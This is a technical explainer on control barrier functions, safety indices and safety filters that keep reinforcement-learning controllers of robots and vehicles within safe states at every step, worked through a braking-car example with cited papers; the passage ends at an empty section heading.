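# Control barrier functions and safety indices as per-step safety conditions in reinforcement learning

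## The problem of staying safe at every step

A control barrier function assigns a number to each state of a system, such as a robot's position and speed. Engineers use it to keep the system inside a chosen region. The number is zero or positive inside the region and negative outside it. If every action keeps the number from falling too fast as it nears zero, a system that starts inside the region never leaves. A safety index works the same way with the opposite sign. Control theorists developed both tools for machines whose equations of motion they could write down. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also used them in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error and often has no such equations.

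In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward, and arrives in a new state. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy. Training runs the policy many times and adjusts it to increase the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. This process does not account for safety unless someone adds it. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving car that earns a high reward by driving fast, which raises its chance of a collision. Learning by trial and error adds another difficulty, because the agent will also try unsafe actions. Zhao and colleagues therefore separate methods that are safe only once training has converged from methods that are safe throughout training.

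### Average cost and per-step limits

The standard way to put safety in is the constrained Markov decision process. The designer defines a cost, for example 1 for every time step the agent spends in a forbidden state and 0 otherwise, and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost per episode stays within a budget b:

E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ b

Here C_t is the cost at step t, and E averages over all the episodes the policy might produce. Lagrangian methods, which add a cost penalty to the reward and adjust its weight until the average meets the budget, address this problem. A per-step constraint demands something else:

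C_t ≤ w for every step t of every episode,

with w = 0 when the cost counts violations.

Suppose the budget is one unsafe step per episode, with no discounting, and an evaluation runs ten episodes. A policy that takes one unsafe step in each episode has an average cost of 1 and meets the budget. A policy that takes no unsafe steps in nine episodes and ten in the other has the same average cost, so it also meets the budget. Both policies violate the per-step constraint ten times. The budget also doesn't limit how bad the worst episode can be, as long as such episodes are rare. A policy can take a thousand unsafe steps in one episode and still meet the budget if it takes none in 999 others.

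Zhao and colleagues report that standard algorithms for the average-cost problem still commit violations when the budget is set to zero. In theory, a zero budget is equivalent to requiring safety at every step, because costs of this kind are never negative and can average zero only if violations have probability zero. They also report that one line of work attributes the violations to the lack of a good way to characterize the cost function. A cost that counts violations is zero in every permitted state, including those from which a crash is already certain.

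An algorithm designed to limit average cost can still exceed the limit in many individual episodes. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, trained several algorithms on four simulated tasks in which a small robot must reach targets or circle an area while avoiding hazards. They recorded the share of episodes in the last fifth of training whose total cost was at most 25. For constrained policy optimization, a widely used algorithm that bounds average cost, the share was 26% on each of the two target-reaching tasks and 58% and 78% on the two circling tasks. The algorithm also exceeded the limit on average cost, most clearly on one of the target-reaching tasks, so the low shares do not only reflect costly episodes hidden by an acceptable average. The paper's own method, which stops pursuing reward whenever the distribution of episode costs drifts from a safe reference, raised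 the share to about 99% on all four tasks. On one target-reaching task, its mean reward over episodes within the limit was 9.8, compared with 19.2 for constrained policy optimization. An episode within the limit can still contain up to 25 units of cost, so even a share of 100% would allow violations.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the field into seven formulations. Four limit an expected value and three require safety with probability one. Wachi and colleagues expect the stricter kind to reduce reward, and they connect control barrier functions to the formulation with a fixed threshold that must hold at every step with probability one. The "with probability one" requirement matters as much as "at every step", because one of the seven formulations limits the *expected* cost at each step, and a policy can satisfy that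 limit even if a few episodes in every hundred are unsafe at the same step. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, likewise note that a bound on expected cost does not by itself keep each trajectory inside a region.

### A car braking before a wall

A car drives straight at a wall. Its distance from the wall is d, in metres, and its closing speed is v, at most 2 m/s. The controller chooses the acceleration u, between −2 and 2 m/s². Writing a prime for the rate of change in time, the motion is

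d' = −v, v' = u.

The car must stay at least 0.5 m from the wall. The *safe set* is the set of states the user allows, here every pair (d, v) with d ≥ 0.5. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), which uses the same model of a car and a wall, instead calls the allowed states the constraint set and keeps "safe set" for a smaller region inside it.

The state d = 1 m, v = 2 m/s lies in the safe set with half a metre to spare. Under full braking, u = −2, the speed after t seconds is 2 − 2t, so the car stops after one second. It needs v²/(2·2) = 4/4 = 1 m to stop but has only 0.5 m. It crosses the half-metre line after 0.29 seconds, still moving at 1.4 m/s, and comes to rest exactly at the wall. Gentler braking would need even more distance. This is therefore a *doomed state*, one that is allowed now but from which no sequence of actions can prevent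 a later violation.

States in which failure has not yet happened but can no longer be avoided have several names in the literature. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call them irrecoverable and give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) uses the term "unviable", and Hobbs and colleagues write of inevitable collision states.

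At closing speed v the car needs v²/4 metres to stop, so it escapes being doomed only if d ≥ 0.5 + v²/4.

| Closing speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Smallest distance that is not doomed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 1.06 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

A third of the states with d between 0.5 and 1.5 m and v between 0 and 2 m/s are doomed.

A controller that only checks whether the next state is allowed can enter states from which a violation is unavoidable. Suppose the car starts at d = 3 m and holds a speed of v = 2 m/s, and the controller checks every 0.1 seconds that the next position is at least 0.5 m from the wall. The car moves 0.2 m per step and passes the check twelve times in a row, which brings it to d = 0.6 m. Even full braking would then put it at 0.41 m one step later, so no action passes, and the car hits the wall at about 1.3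 m/s even if it keeps braking. From the eighth step, at 1.4 m, it could no longer stop before the 0.5 m limit. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Safe Value Functions* that a rule that only keeps the system out of the failure states at each step can run out of actions that satisfy it.

### Sets the car can stay inside

The controller therefore has to keep the system within a smaller set, one where it can stay indefinitely. A set is *forward invariant* if a system that starts inside it never leaves. This depends on the controller as well as the system, so the same region may be forward invariant for a cautious driver but not for a reckless one. A set is *control-invariant* if every state in it has an available action that keeps the system inside, which means that some controller makes the set forward invariant.

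The safe set of the braking car is not control-invariant. At d = 0.5 with any positive closing speed, the distance shrinks at rate v whatever u is, because the action changes the speed and only the speed changes the distance. Now take the states with d ≥ 0.5 + v²/4 while the car is closing, and d ≥ 0.5 when it is standing still or backing away. Call the spare distance s = d − 0.5 − v²/4. While the car closes on the wall,

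s' = −v − (v/2)u = −v(1 + u/2).

Full braking makes this zero, so the spare distance stays constant until the car stops. Coasting uses it up at rate v, and full acceleration at rate 2v. On the edge of the set, where s = 0, full braking is the only action that keeps the car inside, but one such action is enough to make the set control-invariant.

It is also the largest control-invariant set inside the safe set, since every state outside it is either already unsafe or cannot be kept safe by any control. In viability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies such sets, the largest one is called the viability kernel. The states with d ≥ 0.5 + v²/2 form a smaller control-invariant set that never requires braking harder than 1 m/s², but a car moving at 2 m/s must then start to brake 2.5 m from the wall instead of 1.5 m. For a system with many state variables, a designer will usually have to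 accept a similarly conservative set. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the exact kernel by working backwards from the violating states, but Hobbs and colleagues note that methods for finding invariant sets explicitly generally scale badly and may return a set far smaller than the largest one.

Another way to deal with doomed states is to leave the actions unrestricted and make violations expensive. Thomas and colleagues let a violating state trap the agent and pay it a reward of −C at every step from then on. They prove that the optimal policy avoids both forbidden and doomed states if

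C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max,

where rewards lie between r_min and r_max and every doomed state leads to a violation within H steps. For the car, full braking from top speed takes one second, so with steps of 0.1 seconds H is 10. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, any C above 0.11 will do. If the violation could lag the fatal mistake by 500 steps, C would have to exceed about 151. Massiani and colleagues prove a related result, that a large enough finite penalty always exists and that larger ones do no harm in theory, though the smallest sufficient value is often impossible to compute and very large ones can hamper exploration.

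Both results are about optimal policies. A policy is not optimal halfway through training, and a neural network policy is usually not optimal after training either. Thomas and colleagues also point out that an algorithm without a model of the dynamics typically has to commit violations before it learns to avoid them. Barrier functions and safety indices restrict the actions themselves, so in principle the restriction can hold from the first training step.

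### Signs, and the word "barrier"

Two sign conventions are in use. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) write h for the barrier function and protect the states where h ≥ 0. Papers on safety indices use φ and protect the states where φ ≤ 0. While the braking car is closing on the wall, h can be the spare distance d − 0.5 − v²/4, with φ = −h. At d = 1, v = 2, the car can no longer stop 0.5 from the wall, and h = −0.5 and φ = +0.5 both mark the state as unsafe. The simpler choice h = d − 0.5 gives +0.5 there and wrongly marks the state as safe. The letter alone does not identify the convention, since Kushwaha and Biron write h but count h ≤ 0 as safe, which reverses every inequality.

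The word "barrier" comes from numerical optimization, where it means a term added to the quantity being minimized to keep the solution out of an undesirable region. The term typically grows without limit as the solution nears the boundary. For the car, it might be 1/(d − 0.5), which is 10 at d = 0.6, 100 at d = 0.51, and infinite at the line. Ames and colleagues recall that the first control barrier functions also grew without limit at the boundary. The kind now in general use is zero at the boundary and has finite values on both sides, so if noise pushes the car over the line, the controller can use the function to steer back. It is also used to constrain actions rather than added to the objective, so a high reward cannot offset a violation.

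### From a function to a trained policy

To use such a function in reinforcement learning, the designer must first choose one that accounts for doomed states, as the spare distance does but the plain distance does not. The designer must then make sure the function is *feasible*, meaning that at every state where the condition applies, at least one available action satisfies it. Feasibility depends on both the actuators and the function. If the car could brake at only 1 m/s², stopping from 2 m/s would take 2 m, and the set built on v²/4 would contain states from which the car could not stop in time.

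With a feasible function in hand, the controller evaluates the condition at each step for the action the policy proposes. With known equations this is a short calculation, and with only a simulator it means trying the action for one step and looking at the result. If the action fails, the controller corrects it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026)

 describes the component that does this, the safety filter, as independent of the policy: it passes a safe proposal through and modifies an unsafe one. On the edge of the car's protected set, a proposal to accelerate at 1 m/s² becomes full braking. Aircraft already carry a cruder relative of this. Hobbs and colleagues recount how a student F-16 pilot passed out in a hard turn in May 2016 and the jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level,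 and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The last part is training the policy with the correction in place, or building the condition into the learning objective. This is harder than adding a filter to a finished controller. The environment responds to the corrected action rather than the one the policy proposed, and Zhao and colleagues warn that this distorts the reward signal and makes it difficult for the underlying policy to improve.

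## The control barrier function condition

Safety filters, and the training methods built around them, depend on an inequality that limits how fast the barrier function h can decrease. This inequality was developed from a 1942 theorem about equations without actions.

### From Nagumo's theorem to control barrier functions

Mitio Nagumo studied when the solutions of a differential equation stay inside a given set. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) is an English version of the German original. In the modern form of his theorem, the set where h ≥ 0 is forward invariant for a system ẋ = f(x) with no control input exactly when ḣ, the rate of change of h in time, is at least zero at every point on the set's boundary. Only the boundary matters because a trajectory must cross it to leave the set.

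Ames and colleagues also require that the gradient of h, the list of its partial derivatives, not vanish on the edge. Otherwise h can be so flat there that the inequality holds even as the state leaves the set. For example, take a single state variable x with ẋ = −1 and h = x³. At the edge, x = 0, the rate ḣ = −3x² is zero, so the inequality holds, yet x leaves the set.

*Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) applied a similar idea to systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches. A barrier certificate is a function whose zero level separates the unsafe region from every trajectory that starts in a given set, so an engineer can prove safety without computing any trajectories. If h is positive inside the safe region, the usual certificate condition is ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, not only at the edge. An early definition of the control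 barrier function kept this condition and required only that some action satisfy it.

Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere is far too strict for the braking car. While the car closes on the wall, the spare distance h = d − 0.5 − v²/4 falls under every action except full braking, so even a car 100 m from the wall would have to brake as hard as it can. If the condition applied only at the edge, the car could accelerate freely until h = 0 and would then have to switch at once to full braking. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) points out that controllers of this type are discontinuous and can chatter, meaning that they switch rapidly back and forth.

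The version now in use lets h fall, but more slowly the closer it is to zero. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, introduced it in 2014, and the 2016 paper refined it. For control-affine dynamics ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the action u enters linearly, the condition is

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

By the chain rule, the left side of the inequality is ḣ. The function α is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the region, α(h) is large and h may drop quickly. At the edge, α(h) is zero, so h may not drop at all, which is Nagumo's condition again. Outside the region, α(h) is negative and h must rise. The safe action set at a state consists of the actions that satisfy the inequality there, and h is a control barrier function if that set is never empty. Keeping the set nonempty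 when the actuators have limits is a separate design problem.

The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ > 0 is a constant with units of 1/second. This γ is not the discount factor. With γ = 1, h may decrease at a rate of at most 100% of its current value per second.

### Why h stays nonnegative

Suppose the actions along a trajectory satisfy ḣ ≥ −γh at every moment. Compare h with a quantity y that starts at the same value and obeys ẏ = −γy exactly. That equation has the solution y(t) = h(0)e^(−γt), which shrinks toward zero without reaching it. To see that h never drops below y, multiply h by e^(γt) and differentiate:

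d/dt [e^(γt) h(t)] = e^(γt) (ḣ + γh) ≥ 0.

The product never decreases, so it never falls below its starting value h(0). Dividing by e^(γt) gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt).

If h(0) ≥ 0, the right side is never negative, so the system never leaves the region. This argument uses only the bound on ḣ. For a general α, the comparison lemma plays the same role by comparing h with a solution of ẏ = −α(y). The published theorem also requires a Lipschitz continuous controller, one whose action changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state, so that the equations of motion have a unique solution.

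In principle, the condition is also little stricter than forward invariance requires. The 2016 paper proves that if a closed and bounded set is forward invariant, then some α exists for which the inequality holds throughout the set. This result does not extend to unbounded sets, and the paper gives a forward-invariant example for which no α works. In practice, the designer fixes α in advance, and the resulting condition can reject harmless actions.

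### The condition for the braking car

For the car, ∇h = (1, −v/2), f = (−v, 0) and g = (0, 1), so the condition with α(h) = γh reads −v − (v/2)u ≥ −γh. While the car is closing on the wall, this is

u ≤ 2γh/v − 2.

At d = 2.5 m and v = 1.5 m/s, the spare distance is h = 2.5 − 0.5 − 0.5625 = 1.4375 m. With γ = 1 the condition becomes u ≤ −0.083. If the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², the filter replaces that with very light braking.

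The proposed action was not dangerous in itself. After a tenth of a second of it, the car would still have about 1.2 m to spare. But h would have been falling at 2.25 m per second, and the condition allows only 1.44. A larger γ would have let the action through:

| γ (per second) | Largest permitted acceleration at d = 2.5 m, v = 1.5 m/s (m/s²) | Proposal of +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.04 | replaced |
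| 1 | −0.08 | replaced |
| 2 | 1.83 | unchanged |
| 4 | 2.00 (the car's own limit) | unchanged |

All four values of γ give the same safe set, but they change when braking starts and how sharp it is. With a small γ the car brakes early and gently, and with a very large γ it waits almost until the edge of the set to brake. If the policy keeps proposing acceleration, the filtered car approaches the half-metre line ever more slowly without crossing it. As long as h ≥ 0, the upper bound on u never drops below −2, so full braking is always in the safe action set.

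### The nearest permitted action

The filter should change the nominal action u_r as little as possible. Since u may have several components, write a for the vector g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) and b for the number ∇h·f + α(h). The condition becomes a·u + b ≥ 0, and the filter solves

minimize ‖u − u_r‖² subject to a·u + b ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic program, the minimization of a squared expression under linear inequalities. The inequality is linear because the dynamics are control-affine.

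With one constraint and no limits on the actions, no solver is necessary. Let η = a·u_r + b. If η ≥ 0, the nominal action already satisfies the condition and passes through. If η < 0, every permitted u has a·(u − u_r) ≥ |η|. A dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the correction u − u_r has length at least |η|/‖a‖. A correction along a reaches exactly that length, which gives

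u = u_r + (|η|/‖a‖²) a.

For the car, a = −0.75, b = −1.5 + 1.4375 = −0.0625 and u_r = 1, so η = −0.8125. The correction is (0.8125/0.5625) × (−0.75) = −1.083, and the result is −0.083, as before.

Ames, Xu and colleagues built their program to balance safety against a second goal. In their simulation of adaptive cruise control, a car with a desired speed of 22 m/s starts at 18 m/s, 150 m behind another that drives at 10 m/s. The barrier function is the gap between the cars minus the distance the rear car travels in 1.8 seconds at its current speed. A second inequality pushes the speed toward 22 m/s, but the program can violate it for a penalty. The car reached 22 m/s when the gap allowed it, otherwise matched the speed of the car ahead, and kept the required gap throughout. It also accelerated and braked harder than typical comfort limits, because nothing in the program limited the wheel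 force. The researchers addressed this with a new barrier function based on stopping distance.

A robot among many obstacles has one inequality for each. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, derived a closed-form solution for any number of inequalities. Once one knows which inequalities hold with equality at the solution, the rest is linear algebra. The states therefore divide into regions, one for each such combination, and each region has its own formula. Trying every combination becomes slow as inequalities are added, since ten already have 1,024 subsets. The algorithm instead starts with the combination that was right at the previous time step, and calls a solver or a search only if that combination fails a quick check.

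In a simulation of three quadrotors among 16 obstacles, with 54 barrier inequalities and 18 input limits, the algorithm needed the solver at 112 of 2,000 time steps and ran 6.74 times faster on average than solving the program at every step. This speedup matters for reinforcement learning, where a filter has to run in thousands of simulations at once. With 4,096 parallel environments, the method shortened training iterations considerably, and the reduction grew with the number of obstacles. The formula assumes that a permitted action exists and that the binding inequalities are linearly independent. In an aircraft example where a permitted action might not exist, the program included penalized slack to relax the constraints.

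### When the action does not appear

The closed form divides by ‖a‖², so it fails when a is zero. If the designer uses the plain distance h = d − 0.5 for the car, a is zero in every state. Then ḣ = −v, and the condition −v ≥ −γ(d − 0.5) does not depend on u. With γ = 1 and v = 1.5, the condition holds for every action at d = 2.5, including full acceleration, and fails for every action at d = 1.5, including full braking.

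The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the action appears. The spare distance has relative degree one wherever v > 0. The plain distance has relative degree two, because only its second derivative, −u, contains the action. Most position limits in robotics also have relative degree two or more, because motors change velocities and velocities change positions.

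A high-order barrier function applies the condition in stages. For the car, define

ψ = ḣ + p₁h = p₁(d − 0.5) − v,

with p₁ > 0. If ψ never becomes negative, then ḣ ≥ −p₁h, and by the proof above h never becomes negative either. Since ψ contains v, its derivative contains u, so the ordinary condition applies to it:

ψ̇ ≥ −p₂ψ, which means u ≤ p₂ψ − p₁v.

At d = 2.5 and v = 1.5 with p₁ = p₂ = 1, ψ is 0.5 and the bound is u ≤ −1. For higher relative degrees, the designer adds more stages. The car must start with both h ≥ 0 and ψ ≥ 0, so p₁ must be at least v/(d − 0.5) at the start, which is 0.75 here. Ames and colleagues call the version with constant multipliers an exponential control barrier function. In their simulation, it guides a two-legged robot across stepping stones. The program keeps the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, and together these constraints force it to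 land on the stone.

Stacking the stages can require more than the actuators can deliver. Where ψ = 0, the car's bound is u ≤ −p₁v. With p₁ = 2, a car at d = 1.5 and v = 2 must brake at 4 m/s², which is twice its limit. Full braking would still stop it in time. With p₁ = 1, the required braking never exceeds 2 m/s², but a car moving at 2 m/s must stay at least 2.5 m from the wall instead of 1.5 m. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2024) addresses this conflict by penalizing the α functions of the stages, which for the car means lowering p₁.

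Another way around the problem is to build the barrier function from an evasive manoeuvre. The designer fixes a manoeuvre and sets the barrier function to the smallest margin that occurs when following it from the current state. For the car under full braking, the margin is smallest when the car comes to rest, where it equals the spare distance, d − v²/4 − 0.5. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) does this in simulation with a learned manoeuvre, and the resulting condition has relative degree one whatever the dynamics. Ames, Xu and colleagues arrived at the same formula for lane keeping, where the barrier function is the distance to the lane limit (0.9 m from the centre) minus the sideways speed squared over twice the largest sideways acceleration.

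### Starting outside the region

The inequality h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt) also holds when h(0) is negative. In that case it forces h to rise toward zero, so the region attracts nearby states. This helps when noise pushes a system out of the region, and *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to perturbed dynamics. But recovery requires actions that satisfy the condition outside the region too.

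For the spare distance, no such action exists while the car is moving toward the wall, because the set h ≥ 0 is already the largest one the car can stay inside. For example, at d = 1 and v = 2, h is −0.5 and the condition with γ = 1 requires u ≤ −2.5, which is harder braking than the car can manage.

A more cautious barrier function leaves some braking in reserve. Take h = d − 0.5 − v²/2, which assumes braking at only 1 m/s², and suppose a disturbance puts the car at d = 0.8 with v = 1, so that h = −0.2. With γ = 1 the condition is u ≤ −1.2, which the car can satisfy. But if the filter applies only the least braking that the condition allows, h is still about −0.1 when the car has almost stopped. The car comes to rest about 0.4 m from the wall, inside the forbidden half metre, whereas full braking from the start would have stopped it at 0.55 m. Because h recovers gradually, the car can cross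 the real limit before the recovery is complete. A designer who expects disturbances therefore needs a larger γ, a margin, or a separate emergency rule for negative h.

### Unwanted equilibria

A filter can keep a system safe and still prevent it from reaching its goal. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada raised this problem in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020). An asymptotically stable equilibrium is a resting point that draws in nearby states, so a system that gets close enough stays there.

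Filtering actions through the control barrier function condition can leave even a point robot in the plane stuck away from its target. Suppose the robot sets its own velocity, so ẋ = u, and its target is the origin. An obstacle of radius 1 has its centre at (2, 0), and h is the squared distance to that centre minus 1. The nominal controller is u_r = (−x₁, −5x₂), which would bring the robot to the origin from anywhere if there were no obstacle. At (3, 0), the point on the rim farthest from the origin, the controller proposes (−3, 0), which points straight into the obstacle. The condition there forbids any motion toward the centre, and the permitted action nearest to the proposal is zero, so the robot stops. A small sideways push doesn't free it, because the controller's strong pull toward the horizontal axis makes the robot slide back to (3, 0) from anywhere on the rim within 60 degrees of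 that point.

With equal gains, u_r = (−x₁, −x₂), the robot can still come to rest at (3, 0), but the slightest deviation grows and the robot slides around the obstacle to the target. Whether the robot gets trapped therefore depends on the nominal controller as well as the filter, and *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) bases its remedy on this. The paper also cites results showing that filtered systems can enter limit cycles, which are closed paths repeated forever, or diverge without bound, even when the unfiltered controller would reach its target from every starting point.

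Chen and colleagues optimize the nominal controller and the filter together. They adjust the controller's gains, the slope of α, and a matrix that weights changes to each component of the action in the quadratic program. The objective rewards simulated trajectories that end near the target and spend little time far from it. A constraint keeps the nominal controller stabilizing at every training step, so training can stop at any point. In a disc-shaped safe region, the original filtered controller had two unwanted equilibria, one of them stable, and after training none appeared. With five elliptical obstacles in a box, three stable unwanted equilibria became unstable, and every sampled trajectory reached the target.

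For a single round obstacle and a linear nominal controller, an unwanted equilibrium is unavoidable, and the best possible outcome is a single unstable one. The simulated trajectories after training indicated this outcome. The training constraint applies only to the nominal controller, so the evidence that no stable unwanted equilibria remain comes from these simulations. The experiments cover only linear nominal controllers and a point robot moving in the plane with known dynamics.

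To handle several obstacles, Chen and colleagues merge the barrier functions into one smooth function that never exceeds the smallest of them. The closed form for one constraint then applies again, but the permitted region is somewhat smaller. With five functions and the smoothing setting from the experiment, the merged value can lie up to 0.32 below the true minimum. The explicit filter of Mestres and colleagues avoids this loss by keeping the constraints separate. It also makes traps easier to find. When the dynamics, barrier functions and nominal controller are all linear, the filtered controller is linear plus a constant in each region, so an engineer can look for resting points region by region and use standard linear methods to check whether each one attracts nearby states.

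## The safe set algorithm and the safety index

The safe set algorithm leaves the policy's actions unchanged until the system reaches the edge of the protected region, then forces it back toward the interior, whereas a control barrier function constrains the system throughout the region. Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka of the University of California, Berkeley, presented the algorithm in *Control in a Safe Set* in 2014, the same year that Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada introduced the current barrier condition. Liu and Tomizuka were interested in robots that work near people, such as an arm that hands parts to a worker.

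Liu (2017), in *Designing Robot Behavior in Human-Robot Interactions*, pairs two planners for robots that interact with people. The slower planner looks for an efficient path using a rough forecast of the person's movements. The faster one, the safe set algorithm, checks the next action against the latest measurements and, if necessary, replaces it with the nearest action that meets a condition on the safety index φ.

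### Building the index

The designer starts from a function φ0 that is zero or negative exactly in the safe set. To keep a distance d above a minimum d_min, φ0 can be d_min − d. As with the plain distance in the barrier condition, the action often doesn't appear in the rate of change of φ0. The safety index therefore adds time derivatives:

φ = φ0* + k₁φ0' + … + k_mφ0^(m)

Here φ0^(m) is the m-th time derivative of φ0, the k's are constants, and φ0* is a reshaped version of φ0. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) lists three conditions on the design.

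The highest derivative of φ0 in φ must have relative degree one, so that the action appears when φ is differentiated once. For the braking car, φ0 = 0.5 − d and φ0' = v. The derivative of v is u, so φ needs only the first derivative of φ0. An arm controlled through jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, needs the first two. *Safe Interactive Industrial Robots using Jerk-based Safe Set Algorithm* (2022) builds an index for that case.

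The roots of 1 + k₁s + … + k_m s^m = 0 must all be negative real numbers. Otherwise φ0 can overshoot zero even while φ does not. Suppose a jerk-controlled arm is at rest 1 m from its limit, so φ0 = −1 and φ0' = 0, and the controller holds φ0 + k₁φ0' + k₂φ0'' at zero. With k₁ = k₂ = 1 the roots are complex, so φ0 oscillates around zero as it settles, and after 3.6 seconds the arm is 0.16 m past the limit. With k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1 both roots are −1, and the arm approaches the limit without crossing it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the index as a product, (1 + a₁s)(1 + a₂s)…φ0, in *SPARK*, a toolkit for testing safety filters on humanoid robots. Here s stands for differentiation, and any positive a's satisfy the condition.

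Finally, φ0* must be zero or negative in exactly the same states as φ0, but it can have a different shape. For example, d_min² − d² changes sign at the same distance as d_min − d but falls faster as the distance grows. The jerk-based index uses the squared form to curve the boundary of the protected region.

### The form for avoiding collisions

For collision avoidance, a common choice is

φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k·d',

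where d' is the rate of change of the distance, negative while the robot approaches. Liu and Tomizuka use n = 2. Writing v = −d' for the closing speed, φ ≤ 0 means

v ≤ (d^n − d_min^n − σ)/k.

So the index is a speed limit that tightens as the obstacle gets closer. For the braking car it gives these limits:

| Distance (m) | n = 1, k = 1, σ = 0 | n = 1, k = 2, σ = 0 | n = 2, k = 1, σ = 0 | n = 1, k = 1, σ = 0.1 |
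|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 1.90 |

*Largest closing speed with φ ≤ 0, in m/s. The car itself cannot exceed 2 m/s.*

Doubling k halves the permitted speed everywhere. Raising n from 1 to 2 permits more speed at long range and makes the limit drop more steeply as the car approaches. The margin σ lowers the limit at every distance, and at 0.5 m it requires the car to be backing away at 0.1 m/s. In Liu's version, σ covers how far the state can drift in one sampling interval and the error in predicting the person's motion. The brakes may be too weak to keep the car within some of these limits, so k and n have to be chosen to suit the actuators.

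### Why the region is invariant

The protected region consists of the states where φ ≤ 0 and φ0 ≤ 0. Neither condition is enough alone. With n = 1, k = 1 and σ = 0, a car 0.3 m from the wall that is backing away at 0.5 m/s has φ = −0.3, but it is too close, so φ0 > 0. A car 1 m from the wall that is approaching it at 2 m/s has φ0 = −0.5, but its φ is 1.5 and it cannot avoid getting too close.

To leave this region, the system must cross either φ = 0 or d = d_min. At φ = 0, the algorithm permits only actions that make φ fall. At d = d_min, the two distance terms cancel and φ ≤ 0 becomes k·d' ≥ σ, so the robot must be moving away from the obstacle or, if σ is zero, not approaching it. The system is also safe when σ is zero. With n = 1, φ ≤ 0 then means that the gap d − d_min shrinks at a rate of at most the gap divided by k, so a positive gap never reaches zero, by the same exponential argument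 as for barrier functions.

Zhao and colleagues state the invariance result for an index with any number of derivatives, but with two derivatives the starting state must meet a further requirement. For example, suppose k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, with φ0 = −0.1, φ0' = 1 and φ0'' = −1.9. Then φ = −0.1 + 2 − 1.9 = 0, so both conditions hold. Yet if φ stays at zero, φ0 becomes positive after 0.11 seconds. In the product form, the starting state must also satisfy φ0 + a₁φ0' ≤ 0, which this state violates because the left side is 0.9. High-order barrier functions impose the same requirement on their intermediate stages.

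### When the two rules intervene

The safe set algorithm requires φ' ≤ −η when φ ≥ 0, where η is a positive constant, and does not constrain φ' when φ < 0. With h = −φ and α(h) = λh, the barrier rule becomes φ' ≤ −λφ, which applies in every state.

For the car with n = 1, k = 1 and σ = 0, φ = 0.5 − d + v and φ' = v + u. At d = 2.5 m and v = 1.5 m/s, φ is −0.5, so the safe set algorithm lets the policy accelerate at 1 m/s². The barrier rule with α(h) = h requires 1.5 + u ≤ 0.5, so the car must brake at 1 m/s² or more.

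If the policy keeps accelerating, φ reaches zero after 0.19 seconds, with the car at 2.19 m and 1.69 m/s. With η = 0.1 the algorithm then requires braking of at least 1.79 m/s², so the action jumps from +1 to −1.79. Under the barrier rule the braking starts at 1 m/s² and then decreases.

Both rules protect the same region. The first stage of the car's high-order barrier function was ψ = p₁(d − 0.5) − v. With p₁ = 1/k, −kψ = k·v − (d − 0.5), which is the safety index with n = 1 and σ = 0. At this state, the high-order barrier with p₁ = p₂ = 1 also gave u ≤ −1. The methods differ only in how they treat the interior of the region and how fast they reduce φ once it reaches zero.

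Liu and Tomizuka (2018), in *Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots*, warn that switching the constraint on and off can cause oscillation when the controller runs in discrete steps, and they point to a smoothed version. Suppose the car is at v = 1 m/s with φ just below zero, the controller acts every 0.1 seconds, and η = 0.5. Accelerating at 1 m/s² for one unrestricted step raises φ to about 0.2. Braking at between 1.6 and 1.2 m/s² for the next four steps brings φ back below zero, and then the policy can accelerate again.

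### People as moving obstacles

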